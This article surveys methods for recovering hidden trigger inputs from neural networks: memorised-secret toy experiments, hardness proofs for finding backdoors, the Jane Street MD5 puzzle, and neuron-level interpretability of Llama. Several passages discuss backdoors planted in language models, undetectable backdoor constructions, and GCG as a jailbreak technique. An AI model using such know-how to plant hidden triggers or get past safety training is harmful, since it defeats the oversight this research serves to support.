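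Larger networks have far more directions. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) notes that the number of linear regions in a ReLU network grows at most in proportion to n^(dk), for d inputs and k hidden layers of n units. With 10 inputs and 100 units per layer, that limit is roughly 10²⁰ for one hidden layer and 10⁴⁰ for two.

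### Sixteen memorised strings

In June 2026, researchers tested how much this matters in trained networks. They trained small networks to give a high output on 16 secret strings of bits and a low output on every other string, then tried to recover the strings from the trained networks. The output was itself the detector, so they didn't have to search for one. The experiment is a toy version of a problem that *Eliciting bad contexts* poses for language models, which is to find an input on which the model would misbehave, given full access to the model and a way to check each candidate.

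The networks had one, two or three hidden layers and about the same number of parameters at every depth. Each layer first rescaled its input to a standard overall size. The researchers tried four types of hidden unit: ReLU, ReLU² (the square of the ReLU output), bilinear (the product of two weighted sums) and SwiGLU (a smooth gated version common in language models).

The researchers also trained the networks in two ways. In balanced training, half the examples were secrets and half were random strings. Near-miss training replaced the secrets with copies in which each bit had been flipped with a small probability. Most of these copies were not secrets, so the network had to learn to reject them.

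They then ran several searches for inputs with a high output:

- hill-climbing, which starts from a random string and keeps any bit flip that raises the output, in some versions also trying pairs of flips when it gets stuck;
- gradient ascent on continuous inputs, rounded to bits and followed by hill-climbing;
- GCG, which uses gradients to pick promising substitutions and is better known as a way to build prompts that get past a language model's safety training;
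- candidate strings read directly from the weights, with or without hill-climbing afterwards.

Each method could use about 2% of the computation needed to run the network on all 2²⁸ strings of 28 bits. Random guessing with that much computation would find about 0.3 of the 16 secrets. The table gives the average number of secrets that the best method found.

| Hidden units | Balanced, depth 1 | Balanced, depth 2 | Balanced, depth 3 | Near-miss, depth 1 | Near-miss, depth 2 | Near-miss, depth 3 |
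|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 16 | 4.25 | 2 |
| ReLU² | 16 | 16 | 14.5 | 16 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Bilinear | 14.75 | 14.75 | 12 | 12.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| SwiGLU | 16 | 13.75 | 9.5 | 16 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Depth alone made the search only slightly worse, and near-misses alone had almost no effect. Together they reduced the best search to little better than guessing in several networks, even though the networks had learned the strings. When the researchers ran the networks on every possible input, every secret in the deeper near-miss networks scored higher than every other string.

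A four-bit example suggests why training on near-misses makes a secret harder to recover. Suppose the secret is 1011. A network that only has to tell it apart from random strings can produce an output that rises with the number of matching bits. Hill-climbing from 0000 then reaches the secret in three flips, each of which raises the output. If training also includes 1010 and 0011 as strings to reject, the output has to be low for these strings even though each is one bit away from the secret. In the extreme case, the output is equally low for every string except the secret, and the search gets no guidance until it happens to be one flip away.

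Each 28-bit secret has 28 neighbours one bit flip away and 378 two flips away. The sixteen secrets and these neighbours make up at most 6,512 of the roughly 268 million possible strings. The trained networks presumably weren't completely flat, since searches in some of them still did better than chance.

### Reading strings from weights

The first-layer templates were a useful source of candidates. A threshold turns a unit's incoming weights into a string, with 1 for each weight above the threshold and 0 for each weight below it. For the weights (0.9, −0.2, 0.7, 0.1), lowering the threshold gives 0000, 1000, 1010, 1011 and then 1111. A unit with 28 inputs gives at most 29 strings, so trying every string from every unit takes little compute.

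Without any search, this recovered about five of the 16 secrets in the one-layer networks and between 0 and 0.5 in the deeper ones.

The researchers also tried to give deeper units a template by reading strings from products of successive layers' weights, W₂W₁ and W₃W₂W₁, in three-layer ReLU² networks trained on strings of 34 and 64 bits. The products recovered no secrets, and almost everything the method found came from W₁ alone. This is probably because a product of weight matrices leaves out D(x), so templates that never act at the same time can cancel, as in the x1 = x2 example. With a squared ReLU, an active unit's entry in D(x) is twice its weighted sum, instead of 1 as with an ordinary ReLU, so the input direction can change even between inputs that activate the same units.

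To test whether there might be a better way to read the weights that nobody has thought of, the researchers trained a transformer to read them. It took a network's weights as input, with one token for each unit, and produced a probability for every possible string. They trained it on thousands of networks whose secrets they knew, then tested it on networks it had not seen. They made 7,680 networks for the 64-bit case and 51,200 for the one-layer case.

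| Networks | Strings read from units | Same, plus hill-climbing | Weight-reader, top 16 | Weight-reader, top 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 bits, one layer | 2.17 | 15.74 | 7.17 | 10.47 |
| 34 bits, three layers | 0.005 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 64 bits, three layers | 1.51 | 1.68 | 1.82 | 3.28 |

On the 64-bit, three-layer networks, the weight-reader recovered 1.82 secrets, more than any other method but not much more than the 1.51 recovered by thresholding individual units. On one-layer networks it did much worse than hill-climbing. On the 34-bit networks it overfitted, improving on its training examples while getting worse on new ones. It isn't clear why shorter strings should be harder to recover, although these networks had half as many units per layer as the 64-bit ones.

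The averages also hide large differences within a single network. In the 64-bit case, the weight-reader typically gave the easiest secret a probability of about 1 in 5,000, compared with 1 in 2⁶⁴ for a blind guess. For the hardest secret, its probability was only about 80 times that of a blind guess. The researchers had kept the weight-reader's output stage simple, hoping to reverse-engineer the extraction algorithm it learned, but they didn't manage that either.

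### Why no method works on every network

These failures leave open the possibility of a much better method. However, there is a limit on how good it could be. *Finding backdoors mechanistically is NP-hard* proves that no fast method can always tell whether a ReLU network has an input that pushes its output above a threshold, unless there is also a fast method for 3-SAT. In 3-SAT, the task is to find out whether some choice of true and false makes a formula such as

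(x1 or x2 or not x3) and (not x1 or x3 or x4)

true. A fast method for 3-SAT would give fast methods for the whole class of problems called NP, in which a proposed solution is easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

The proof turns any formula of this kind into a network with one hidden layer. A network's inputs can be any numbers, so the first job is to reward inputs that stand for true (+1) or false (−1). Four ReLU units do this for each variable:

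g(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) − 2·ReLU(−x − 1)

For example, g(0) = 0, g(0.5) = 0.5, g(1) = 1 and g(1.5) = 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. The function rises as its input moves away from zero in either direction, peaks at 1 when the input is +1 or −1, and falls beyond those points. With n variables, the sum of the g terms can reach n only if every variable is exactly +1 or −1.

One more unit for each bracket subtracts a penalty if the bracket is false. For (x1 or x2 or not x3), the penalty term is

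−ReLU(−x1 − x2 + x3 − 2)

The bracket is false only if x1 and x2 are −1 and x3 is +1. The sum inside is then 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1, and the output falls by 1. For any other choice of +1 and −1, at least one of the three terms is negative, so the sum is at most −1 and ReLU sets it to 0. The output can therefore reach n if and only if some choice makes every bracket true. A method that could always find a triggering input quickly could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

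Every hidden unit in this network is a first-layer unit with at most three non-zero weights, all of them +1 or −1, so the templates are about as readable as they could be. The problem is hard because, even after interpreting every unit correctly, one must still find an input that satisfies all of the requirements at once.

Froese and colleagues go further and find that, for a fixed number of layers, checking the linear regions one by one is essentially the best possible approach in the worst case, assuming that 3-SAT takes exponential time. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) shows that it is NP-hard to decide whether any input between 0 and 1 makes the output exactly zero, even for ReLU networks with a single input and at most four units per layer. Such networks need many layers, so the difficulty here comes from depth.

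These are worst-case results about networks built to be difficult, and training may rarely produce similar ones. *Finding backdoors mechanistically is NP-hard* treats detecting deliberately planted backdoors as a separate problem. It cites a proof by Goldwasser and colleagues that an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test detects much better than guessing. It also reports a conjecture that detection is easy when backdoors arise in ordinary training.

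The near-miss networks are some evidence on that last case. They were trained by ordinary gradient descent, with no attacker scrambling them, and existing methods still recovered very little from the deeper ones. But recovering an input requires more than detecting that one exists, and the experiment included only a handful of methods.

### Jane Street's equality check

In February 2025 the trading firm Jane Street published a neural network and challenged readers to work out what it did. The puzzle page included the weights, a suggestion to start with the last two layers, and one example, in which the text "vegetable dog" produced the output 0. The firm's 2026 account of the puzzle follows one solver, a university student called Alex.

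Alex could see immediately that nobody had trained this network, because all the weights were whole numbers. The last hidden layer had 48 units, arranged as three copies of a group of 16. The copies had the same incoming weights, and their biases differed by 1 from one copy to the next. The outgoing weights were 1 for the first copy, −2 for the second and 1 for the third.

Each group of 16 handles 16 bytes, which are whole numbers from 0 to 255. For one byte, let v be the value that the network has computed and x the value it compares v with. The three units for that byte together contribute

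ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2·ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1)

| v − x | First term | Second term | Third term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −4 | 3 | 0 |

If v is smaller than x, all three terms are zero. If v is larger by some amount d, the sum is (d − 1) − 2d + (d + 1) = 0. The result is 1 if the bytes match and 0 if they don't. This is the same function as the detector for x1 = x2 above, except that the biases hold one of the two numbers.

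The final unit adds the 16 results and a bias of −15. The total is 1 if all 16 bytes match, 0 if 15 match, and negative if fewer match. *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026), a later solution, gives an output of −15 for "vegetable dog", where Jane Street gives 0. The later solution applied no ReLU to the final unit, which would explain the difference.

Anyone who understands this structure can read the target from the biases. For example, the first target byte is 199, and the three units that test for it have biases of −200, −199 and −198. Alex now knew where the detector was, how it worked and which 16 numbers would activate it. But those numbers had to come from more than 2,700 earlier layers, and Alex still needed text that would make the layers produce them.

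### Two million nodes and two solvers

Alex first traced connections to look for recognisable circuits, then turned to automatic solvers after some hours. An integer linear program is a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. A ReLU isn't linear, but the program can include it by adding one whole-number unknown that records whether the ReLU is active. Alex converted the whole network this way and started a solver, which ran for a long time without producing an answer.

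The next idea was to shrink the problem. In about 1,500 of the layers, 80% of the units only passed a number along unchanged. This makes sense, because each layer can read only from the layer before it, and a value needed later has to travel through every layer in between. Alex simplified the network in several ways:

- merging a unit with its predecessor if its only incoming connection had a weight of 1;
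- bypassing the ReLU in units whose incoming weights were all positive, since their sums could never fall below zero;
- combining units in the same layer that had identical inputs.

Repeating these and similar steps reduced the network from about 2 million nodes to 75,000. The solver still didn't finish.

Alex then worked out the largest value each node could take, layer by layer. Many nodes could hold only 0 or 1, which made it practical to switch to a SAT solver, a program that searches for true and false values that satisfy a logical formula. Alex gave each node a true-or-false variable for every value it could take, which produced about 200,000 variables. After a day, the solver had reduced these to 20,000 but made no further progress.

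Alex now suspected that the remaining core was hard by design. Somebody had made the network as a puzzle, and a hash function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse, would be an obvious thing to put in it. The pattern of layer widths repeated 32 times, and according to ChatGPT, nearly all common hash functions use 32 blocks of computation. This was weak evidence, so Alex tested the idea by entering some text, calculating its hash with several common functions, and comparing the results with the bytes that reached the last hidden layer. Only MD5 matched. Another solver counted 64 repeated sections, which fits MD5 better because it has 64 steps.

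MD5 turns a message of any length into 128 bits, or 16 bytes, by repeatedly mixing parts of the message using logical operations, addition and shifts in bit positions. ReLU units can do all of this. For bits a and b, ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1 only if both are 1, much as h3 responds to x3 and x4 together, and a + b − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Addition was the awkward part for Jane Street because of the carrying, and took about 20 layers each time.

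### Knowing the hash and not the text

The solvers had failed because Alex had unknowingly been asking them to reverse all 64 steps of MD5, which is meant to make it infeasible to calculate a message from its hash. Researchers have used the same kind of solver to attack shortened versions of MD5. In *Inverting Cryptographic Hash Functions via Cube-and-Conquer*, Zaikin (2022) reversed a 28-step version for four different hashes, and later reached 29 steps.

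Security experts have abandoned MD5 for signatures because attackers can easily produce two messages with the same hash. But that attack requires choosing both messages. Jane Street had already fixed the hash, and finding a message that matches a fixed hash is much harder. The best known attack on a fixed hash, from 2026, would take about 2^122.4 steps.

Gradients don't help either, because changing one letter of the text scrambles the whole hash. The number of matching bytes is visible inside the network, so a search could try to increase it even while the final output stays at 0. But a text whose hash matches in three of the 16 bytes is no closer to the answer than one whose hash matches in none, and a text that differs from the answer by one letter looks no more promising than any other. MD5 was designed to behave this way, whereas the near-miss networks had to learn something similar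 from examples.

Alex's next lead was that the network computed the wrong MD5 hash for inputs longer than 32 characters. Alex matched the network's units to the variables in an ordinary MD5 program and traced the error to the first seven layers, which calculate the length of the message. The network encoded a length of 384 bits as 384, 0, 0 and 0 instead of the bytes 128, 1, 0 and 0 (384 = 128 + 1 × 256).

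This took two days and produced a modified MD5 formula that also described the network correctly on long inputs. The new formula looked just as hard to reverse. Alex wrote to Jane Street about the discovery and learned that the error was an accident.

The only way left was to guess. Jane Street had left hints that the answer was two lowercase English words with a space between them. Alex had already tried the 100 million pairs from a list of the 10,000 most common words, without success. A longer list contained the answer, "bitter lesson", which is the title of a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton.

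The hints made a brute-force search feasible. An old graphics card that calculates 200 million MD5 hashes per second can test 100 million word pairs in half a second. A list of 100,000 words would give 10 billion pairs and take less than a minute. Trying 2¹²⁸ messages at the same speed would take about 5 × 10²² years. The solver who had counted 64 sections also found that testing guesses by calculating MD5 directly was about 1,000 times faster than running the model.

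*Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* reports a solution in about 1.2 seconds and says that the thousands of middle layers were never needed. Only someone who already knows that those layers compute MD5 can skip them. The short list of candidate phrases also came from Sutton's essay, and the answer was the first entry. The reported time is therefore a very poor guide to how long it would take to find an unknown phrase.

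### Learned entanglement and one-way functions

Inputs are hard to recover from both the near-miss networks and Jane Street's network, but for different reasons. Alex eventually understood Jane Street's network well enough to say what its parts did, predict its output with a separate program, and describe its mistakes. This understanding didn't reveal the input text, because MD5 is hard to reverse even for people who know exactly how it works.

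Nobody has an explanation of that kind for the trained networks. Detectors for the different secrets seem to share units across several layers, and neither thresholding the weights nor multiplying them together separates the detectors. A full account of how these networks recognise their strings might make the strings easy to recover. Sixteen strings of 64 bits total only 1,024 bits, and there is no particular reason to think that gradient descent has protected them with anything like a hash function. But nobody has shown that an efficient way to extract them exists.

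The two obstacles also call for different kinds of help. Random bit strings give no clues for guessing, so progress on the near-miss networks has to come from better ways of reading weights or from evidence about training. For example, the researchers suggest giving the weight-reader the secrets too and asking which other strings would trigger the network, since a developer often has the training data and mainly wants to know how the behaviour generalises. In Jane Street's case, better interpretation would not have helped further, because the missing information was how the puzzle-maker was likely to choose a phrase.

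*Eliciting bad contexts* considers the similar possibility that it might be easier for a language model to recognise that some bad input exists than to construct one. It guesses that this accounts for only a minority of the problem in practice. Jane Street's network is the extreme case, since it recognises "bitter lesson" perfectly but its weights give no practical way to work out the phrase. Still, people who plant triggers in language models often choose words or short phrases, and a readable check lets an investigator test guesses quickly.

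## Grammar neurons in an eight-billion-parameter language model

Anyone could find the detector in Jane Street's network by looking at its last two layers. A trained language model has no comparable clue to where a detector is, and it has far more candidates. Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in 2024, has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, or 458,752 in total. With a small contrast set, thousands of them will look like perfect detectors by chance.

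### How many neurons separate the inputs by chance

Suppose a neuron has nothing to do with the condition, and we record its activation on four flagged and four normal inputs. If no two activations are equal, every set of four inputs is equally likely to have the four highest activations. There are 70 such sets, and only one consists of the four flagged inputs, so the neuron has a 1 in 70 chance of an AUC of 1. Across the whole model, about 6,550 unrelated neurons will have an AUC of 1, and about as many will have an AUC of 0.

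Matched pairs remove confounders, but the number of pairs needed depends on the test a neuron must pass. If a neuron only has to be more active on the flagged member of every pair, an unrelated neuron has a one in two chance of passing on each pair.

| Contrast set | Chance that an unrelated neuron passes | Expected number in Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 flagged and 4 normal inputs | 1 in 70 | 6,554 |
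| 10 flagged and 10 normal inputs | 1 in 184,756 | 2.5 |
| 4 matched pairs | 1 in 16 | 28,672 |
| 10 matched pairs | 1 in 1,024 | 448 |
| 20 matched pairs | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.4 |

A few more inputs make a big difference, and so does testing the top-ranked neurons on inputs that weren't used to rank them. A real detector would pass every such test, but of the 6,554 lucky neurons in the first row, only about 94 would also separate four new flagged inputs from four new normal ones, and about one would pass a third test of the same size. Counting a neuron separately at each token position increases the number of candidates, to about 2.75 million for a prompt of six tokens.

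Neuroscientists face the same problem. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose signals predicted the emotions in the photographs, because the analysis did not correct for the number of spots tested. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that AI interpretability has a similar problem, since several popular methods give plausible explanations even of networks with random weights. They recommend testing every finding against explicit alternatives.

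### Scoring neurons by their effect on the output

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses much larger sets of contrasting sentence pairs to find the neurons that make Llama's verbs agree with their subjects. The sentences in each pair are unfinished and differ only in whether one noun is singular or plural.

| Prompt | Correct verb | Changed prompt | Correct verb |
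|---|---|---|---|
| The parents | are | The parent | is |
| The athlete that the managers | like | The athlete that the manager | likes |
| The athlete that the managers like | does | The athletes that the managers like | do |
| The secretaries near the cars | have | The secretary near the cars | has |

The last two types include a second noun that doesn't affect the answer. "The secretary near the cars" needs a singular verb even though the nearest noun is plural, so a neuron that responds only to the nearest noun won't give the right answer.

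The behaviour to explain is m, the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the other form. (The scores are logits, the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities.) A simple way to estimate how much a neuron contributes to m is

attribution = (v(x) − v(x′)) × ∂m/∂v

Here v(x) and v(x′) are the neuron's activations on the original and the changed prompt. The gradient, ∂m/∂v, measures how quickly m changes as the neuron's activation rises, including effects through later layers. In the four-unit network, the formula gives 0.5 × 20 = 10 for h3 and 3 × 0 = 0 for h4, the same as the contributions calculated earlier. In a deep network, the gradient takes the place of the outgoing weight.

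Patching every neuron separately would take 458,752 runs for each pair of prompts. A backward pass, which works back from the output to the input, calculates the gradients for all the neurons at once.

Both factors in the formula matter. *do we need sparsity afterall*, a LessWrong post about a smaller model, describes many neurons with a large gradient but almost the same activation on both prompts, and many others with a large difference in activation but almost no gradient. Neither kind carried the effect from one prompt to the other.

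### Integrated gradients and RelP

A gradient is reliable only for small changes. As an invented example, suppose

m = 10·(ReLU(v) − ReLU(v − 1))

so that m rises from 0 to 10 as v goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 10. If v is 4 on the original prompt and 0 on the changed one, patching the neuron lowers m by 10. But the gradient at v = 4 is zero, so the attribution is zero too.

Integrated gradients solve this by averaging the gradient over the whole path from v(x′) to v(x). In the example, the gradient is 10 for the first quarter of the path and 0 for the rest, so the average is 2.5 and the attribution is 4 × 2.5 = 10. In practice, one estimates the average from a few points on the path. With ten evenly spaced points (0.4, 0.8, ..., 4), only the first two have a gradient of 10, so the average is 2 and the attribution is 8. Arora and colleagues used ten steps, which takes ten backward passes.

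Their alternative, RelP (relevance patching), takes one backward pass. The model runs as usual, but the gradient calculation treats three things as constants:

- the weight that each attention head gives to each position;
- the factor that rescales the residual stream before each layer reads it;
- the σ(z) in the neurons' nonlinear function, z·σ(z), where σ(z) lies between 0 and 1.

Llama's gated neurons need one more adjustment because each neuron's activation is the product of two sums. If the sums are 3 and 2, the activation is 6, but multiplying each sum by its gradient and adding the results gives 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12, twice the activation. RelP halves the gradient at each such multiplication so that the total attribution stays the same from layer to layer.

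RelP is still an approximation. It would not fix the problem in the invented example, because both ReLUs are active at v = 4 and treating them as linear still gives a gradient of zero. Arora and colleagues therefore used RelP only to choose neurons and ran their tests on the original model.

### Faithfulness and completeness

For each type of sentence, Arora and colleagues scored the neurons on 300 pairs, took the k neurons with the highest scores as the circuit, and tested it on 40 new pairs. With 300 pairs, chance separation is no longer a concern. They used two measures:

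faithfulness = (m(circuit only) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

completeness = (m(circuit removed) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

Each m is an average over the test pairs. "All" is the intact model, and "none" is the model with every candidate neuron fixed at its mean. "Circuit only" fixes everything outside the circuit, and "circuit removed" fixes only the circuit.

Suppose m is 5 in the intact model, 1 with no neurons working, 4.8 with only the circuit, and 1.2 with the circuit removed. Faithfulness is then 3.8/4 = 0.95, and completeness is 0.2/4 = 0.05. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. (The name is confusing, since a more complete circuit has a lower score.)

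Faithfulness measures whether the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, and completeness measures whether the model can still produce it with the circuit removed. If either of two neurons is enough, a circuit containing only one of them has a faithfulness of 1, the best score. Its completeness is also 1, the worst score, because the other neuron still produces the behaviour.

With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect scores on both measures, averaged over the four sentence types. That is about 0.04% of the model's MLP neurons, though the count includes some neurons more than once, at different token positions. Integrated gradients needed more neurons to score as well.

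These neurons are only part of the mechanism, because the attention heads kept working throughout. In "The secretaries near the cars", attention still has to carry the information that the subject is plural to the position where the model predicts the verb. The connections between neurons are also much less sparse than the neurons themselves. When Arora and colleagues started with the top 1,000 neurons and removed the weakest connections between them, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness.

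They also repeated the ranking without the changed prompts, replacing v(x′) with zero. MLP neurons again gave much smaller circuits than the other units they tried, and RelP again did better than integrated gradients. This result is useful because matched pairs are often hard to make. But the test still measured the output by the difference between the correct and incorrect verb forms, so someone had to know which behaviour to look for.

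Leaving out the second prompt also has a drawback, because a neuron that is equally active on both prompts scores zero in the paired version but can score highly when the baseline is zero. In their later case studies, which used the unpaired version, Arora and colleagues had to remove 12 neurons by hand because these neurons were active in every dataset and at many positions.

### What the grammar neurons respond to

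Reading the input from the weights, as we did for h3, isn't practical here because each neuron's template applies to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues instead looked at the texts that activated each neuron most strongly and at descriptions written by another language model.

For sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", the leading neurons at the subject and the word after it were mostly in middle layers and responded to whether a noun was singular or plural. One neuron in layer 17 was active on plural nouns in several languages. At the last word before the verb, the leading neurons were in late layers and were more related to the verb's form. It is plausible that the model processes the noun's number before the verb's form.

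The automatic descriptions were much less helpful. The one for positive activations of the layer-17 neuron mentions words for qualities or categories, not plurals.

The same problem occurs in arithmetic. Arora and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned version of Llama all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose attribution depended on the last digit of the answer. For every digit, at least one neuron had an AUC of 0.9 or more, or 0.1 or less. One neuron for answers ending in 7 had an AUC of 0.990, but its description is about the format of years, such as 2017 and 1797, in texts about American presidents. Both years end in 7, but few readers would guess the neuron's role in addition from that clue.

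To check for false positives in the addition experiment, the researchers also searched for neurons that track the remainder after division by other numbers. Addition in base 10 gives the model little reason to track remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9, and the AUCs for these stayed between about 0.4 and 0.6. The search therefore doesn't find a detector for every property it is used to look for.

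### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

A model may answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" by first identifying the state as Texas. Researchers at Anthropic had used learned features to find evidence of this step in a different model, and Arora and colleagues looked for it in Llama's neurons.

RelP picked out 257 neurons for the Dallas question. From these, the researchers chose 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups labelled "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They multiplied the activations of each group by a number between −4 and 4. Scaling any group except "state" changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states.

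Some caution about the labels is warranted because the researchers already knew the six categories from the earlier work, selected fewer than a tenth of the neurons by hand, and chose a multiplier for each group. In addition, one of the two neurons labeled "Dallas" responds mainly to Houston.

A test of the layer 23 neuron with the highest attribution in the "say a capital" group is more convincing because it covered 50 such questions. For most of them, the researchers could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital by setting the neuron's activation somewhere between zero and twice its usual value.

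### Are neurons the right units?

Many researchers had given up on individual neurons by the time of these experiments. Anthropic called uninterpretable neurons a serious roadblock in *decomposing language models into understandable components*, which introduced its work on learned features. If features share neurons because of superposition, as the yellow square shared two units with wheels and fur, ranking single neurons will find only pieces of a feature. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* gives evidence for this in AlexNet, an early image classifier, where it found that neurons were a worse basis for explaining the network than the principal components of its activations.

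Arora and colleagues reply that earlier circuit research often mistakenly used the MLP's output, after the outgoing weights, instead of the activations of the neurons themselves. The activations form a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture makes features more likely to line up with individual neurons, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. This doesn't guarantee that the features will line up.

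The outgoing weights then mix the neurons' activations. For example, if a neuron's outgoing weights are 0.6 and 0.8, an activation of 5 adds 3 to one output number and 4 to another, and hundreds of other neurons add to the same two numbers. Preserving the neuron's effect means preserving both outputs, including what the other neurons added. Llama's MLP outputs have 4,096 numbers, and a single neuron can affect all of them. In the grammar experiments, circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs.

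With RelP, neuron circuits were also about as small as circuits of SAE features that scored the same. The SAE circuits had some advantage because they could include the SAE's error (the part of the activations it failed to reconstruct) as an extra component. Results were similar in two Gemma 2 models, where using a larger SAE made little difference.

These results show that finding the neurons a model uses for grammar doesn't require SAEs. A neuron that helps with plurals could still do something unrelated in other texts, so the results don't establish that each of the 200 neurons has a single meaning. Arora and colleagues also say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

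The dispute sharpened in October 2026, when Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for neurons that respond to several things. Cammarata had helped write the paper that described the unit for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and now thinks that paper misread the evidence. On this account, neurons come to detect new things related to those they already detect. For example, one neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy". Cammarata's preliminary estimate for the language model Qwen3-32B is that about 90% of neurons have one main job (counting positive and negative activations separately), but Cammarata warns that the figure depends on what counts as a separate job.

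*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) supported this with measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only some of its groups of neurons. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the groups chosen for each token raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of neurons, and other models used them to predict whether a neuron would be active on a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text. The descriptions also made it possible to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This can recover an input for a deep neuron without reading its weights, but the descriptions come from experiments on the neuron, which may miss its response to a rare trigger.

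inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, responded by applying the same error limit to 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest and largest models, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. This is compatible with the result on grammar. Two hundred neurons may be enough to choose between "is" and "are", but predicting the next word well takes far more.

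Some of the disagreement comes from asking what activates a neuron, when it may be more useful to ask what the neuron does. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama that is active on a question about password-cracking software and on one about the Gospels. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

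In Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), neurons chosen without labelled examples detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches. Classifiers trained on labelled examples usually did better still.

### Neuron communities

The experiments on grammar and capitals began with a behaviour that someone had chosen. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, started from ten million ordinary prompts and looked for groups of neurons that the base version of Llama 3.1 8B uses together:

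1. For each prompt, score every neuron by its activation times the gradient of the log probability of the model's top prediction, ignoring the sign, and keep the top five in each layer.
2. Connect pairs of neurons that appear together much more often than their individual frequencies would predict.
3. Use a clustering algorithm to divide the resulting graph into communities, and keep those with at most 128 neurons.
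4. Test the communities on new prompts.

The tests use KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero if they are identical. A community has to pass three tests in the same set of layers. Zeroing the community must change the model's predictions substantially (a divergence of at least 0.7), and zeroing all the other neurons in those layers must leave them nearly the same (at most 0.2). Finally, zeroing the community and the other neurons together must change the predictions by at least 0.7. Without the third test, any group would count as sufficient in layers that didn't matter for the prompt. The last two tests leave in place a few "always on" neurons, which matter for a large share of prompts.

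One community of six neurons, spread across six layers, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Llama completes "Diagnostic services play an" with "essential", but switches to "crucial" when the six neurons are off. On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping the six and four always-on neurons while zeroing the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers gave a median of only 0.053.

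The researchers then removed different combinations of the six neurons. They still kept the layers' other neurons off, except for the always-on ones. Each of the six is in a different layer, so we can name them by layer.

| Neurons kept | Average divergence from normal predictions |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
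| Only layer 14 | 0.68 |
| Only layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| None | 4.56 |

Removing the six neurons one at a time would suggest that none of them matters. The layer-14 neuron produces most of the effect on its own, but the others compensate when it is missing. This is another either-or pattern, so more than one small set of neurons can pass the same test. Other communities are less redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the prompt, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

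In total, the communities passed all three tests in at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, and in at least 12 layers on 3.3%. On the other prompts, the model may not rely on small groups of neurons, or the method may have missed them. The method examines only the last token, for example, so it can't find a group whose neurons work at different positions.

A smaller experiment with one million prompts compared ways of scoring neurons in the first step.

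| Score | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 9.94% |
| Gradient only | 6.31% |
| Activation only | 2.72% |
| Communities with shuffled members | 2.91% |

Choosing neurons by the size of their activation was no better than randomly shuffling the communities' members. This result doesn't directly apply to contrast methods, which compare activations between two groups of inputs, but it is another reason to include the gradient when ranking neurons in a large model.

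### Task-selective neurons in six models

If grammar neurons are specialised, removing them should harm grammar and little else. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) tested this in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Its 46 tasks covered language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic and code), reasoning about the physical world, and social reasoning. Each task consisted of matched pairs with different correct answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16.

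For each task, the researchers ranked neurons by the difference in activation multiplied by the gradient and selected the top 0.1%. The selected sets overlapped by 12.9% on average for tasks in the same area and by 3.0% for tasks in different areas. Two random sets of that size would overlap by at most about 0.1%, so even tasks in different areas shared many more neurons than expected by chance.

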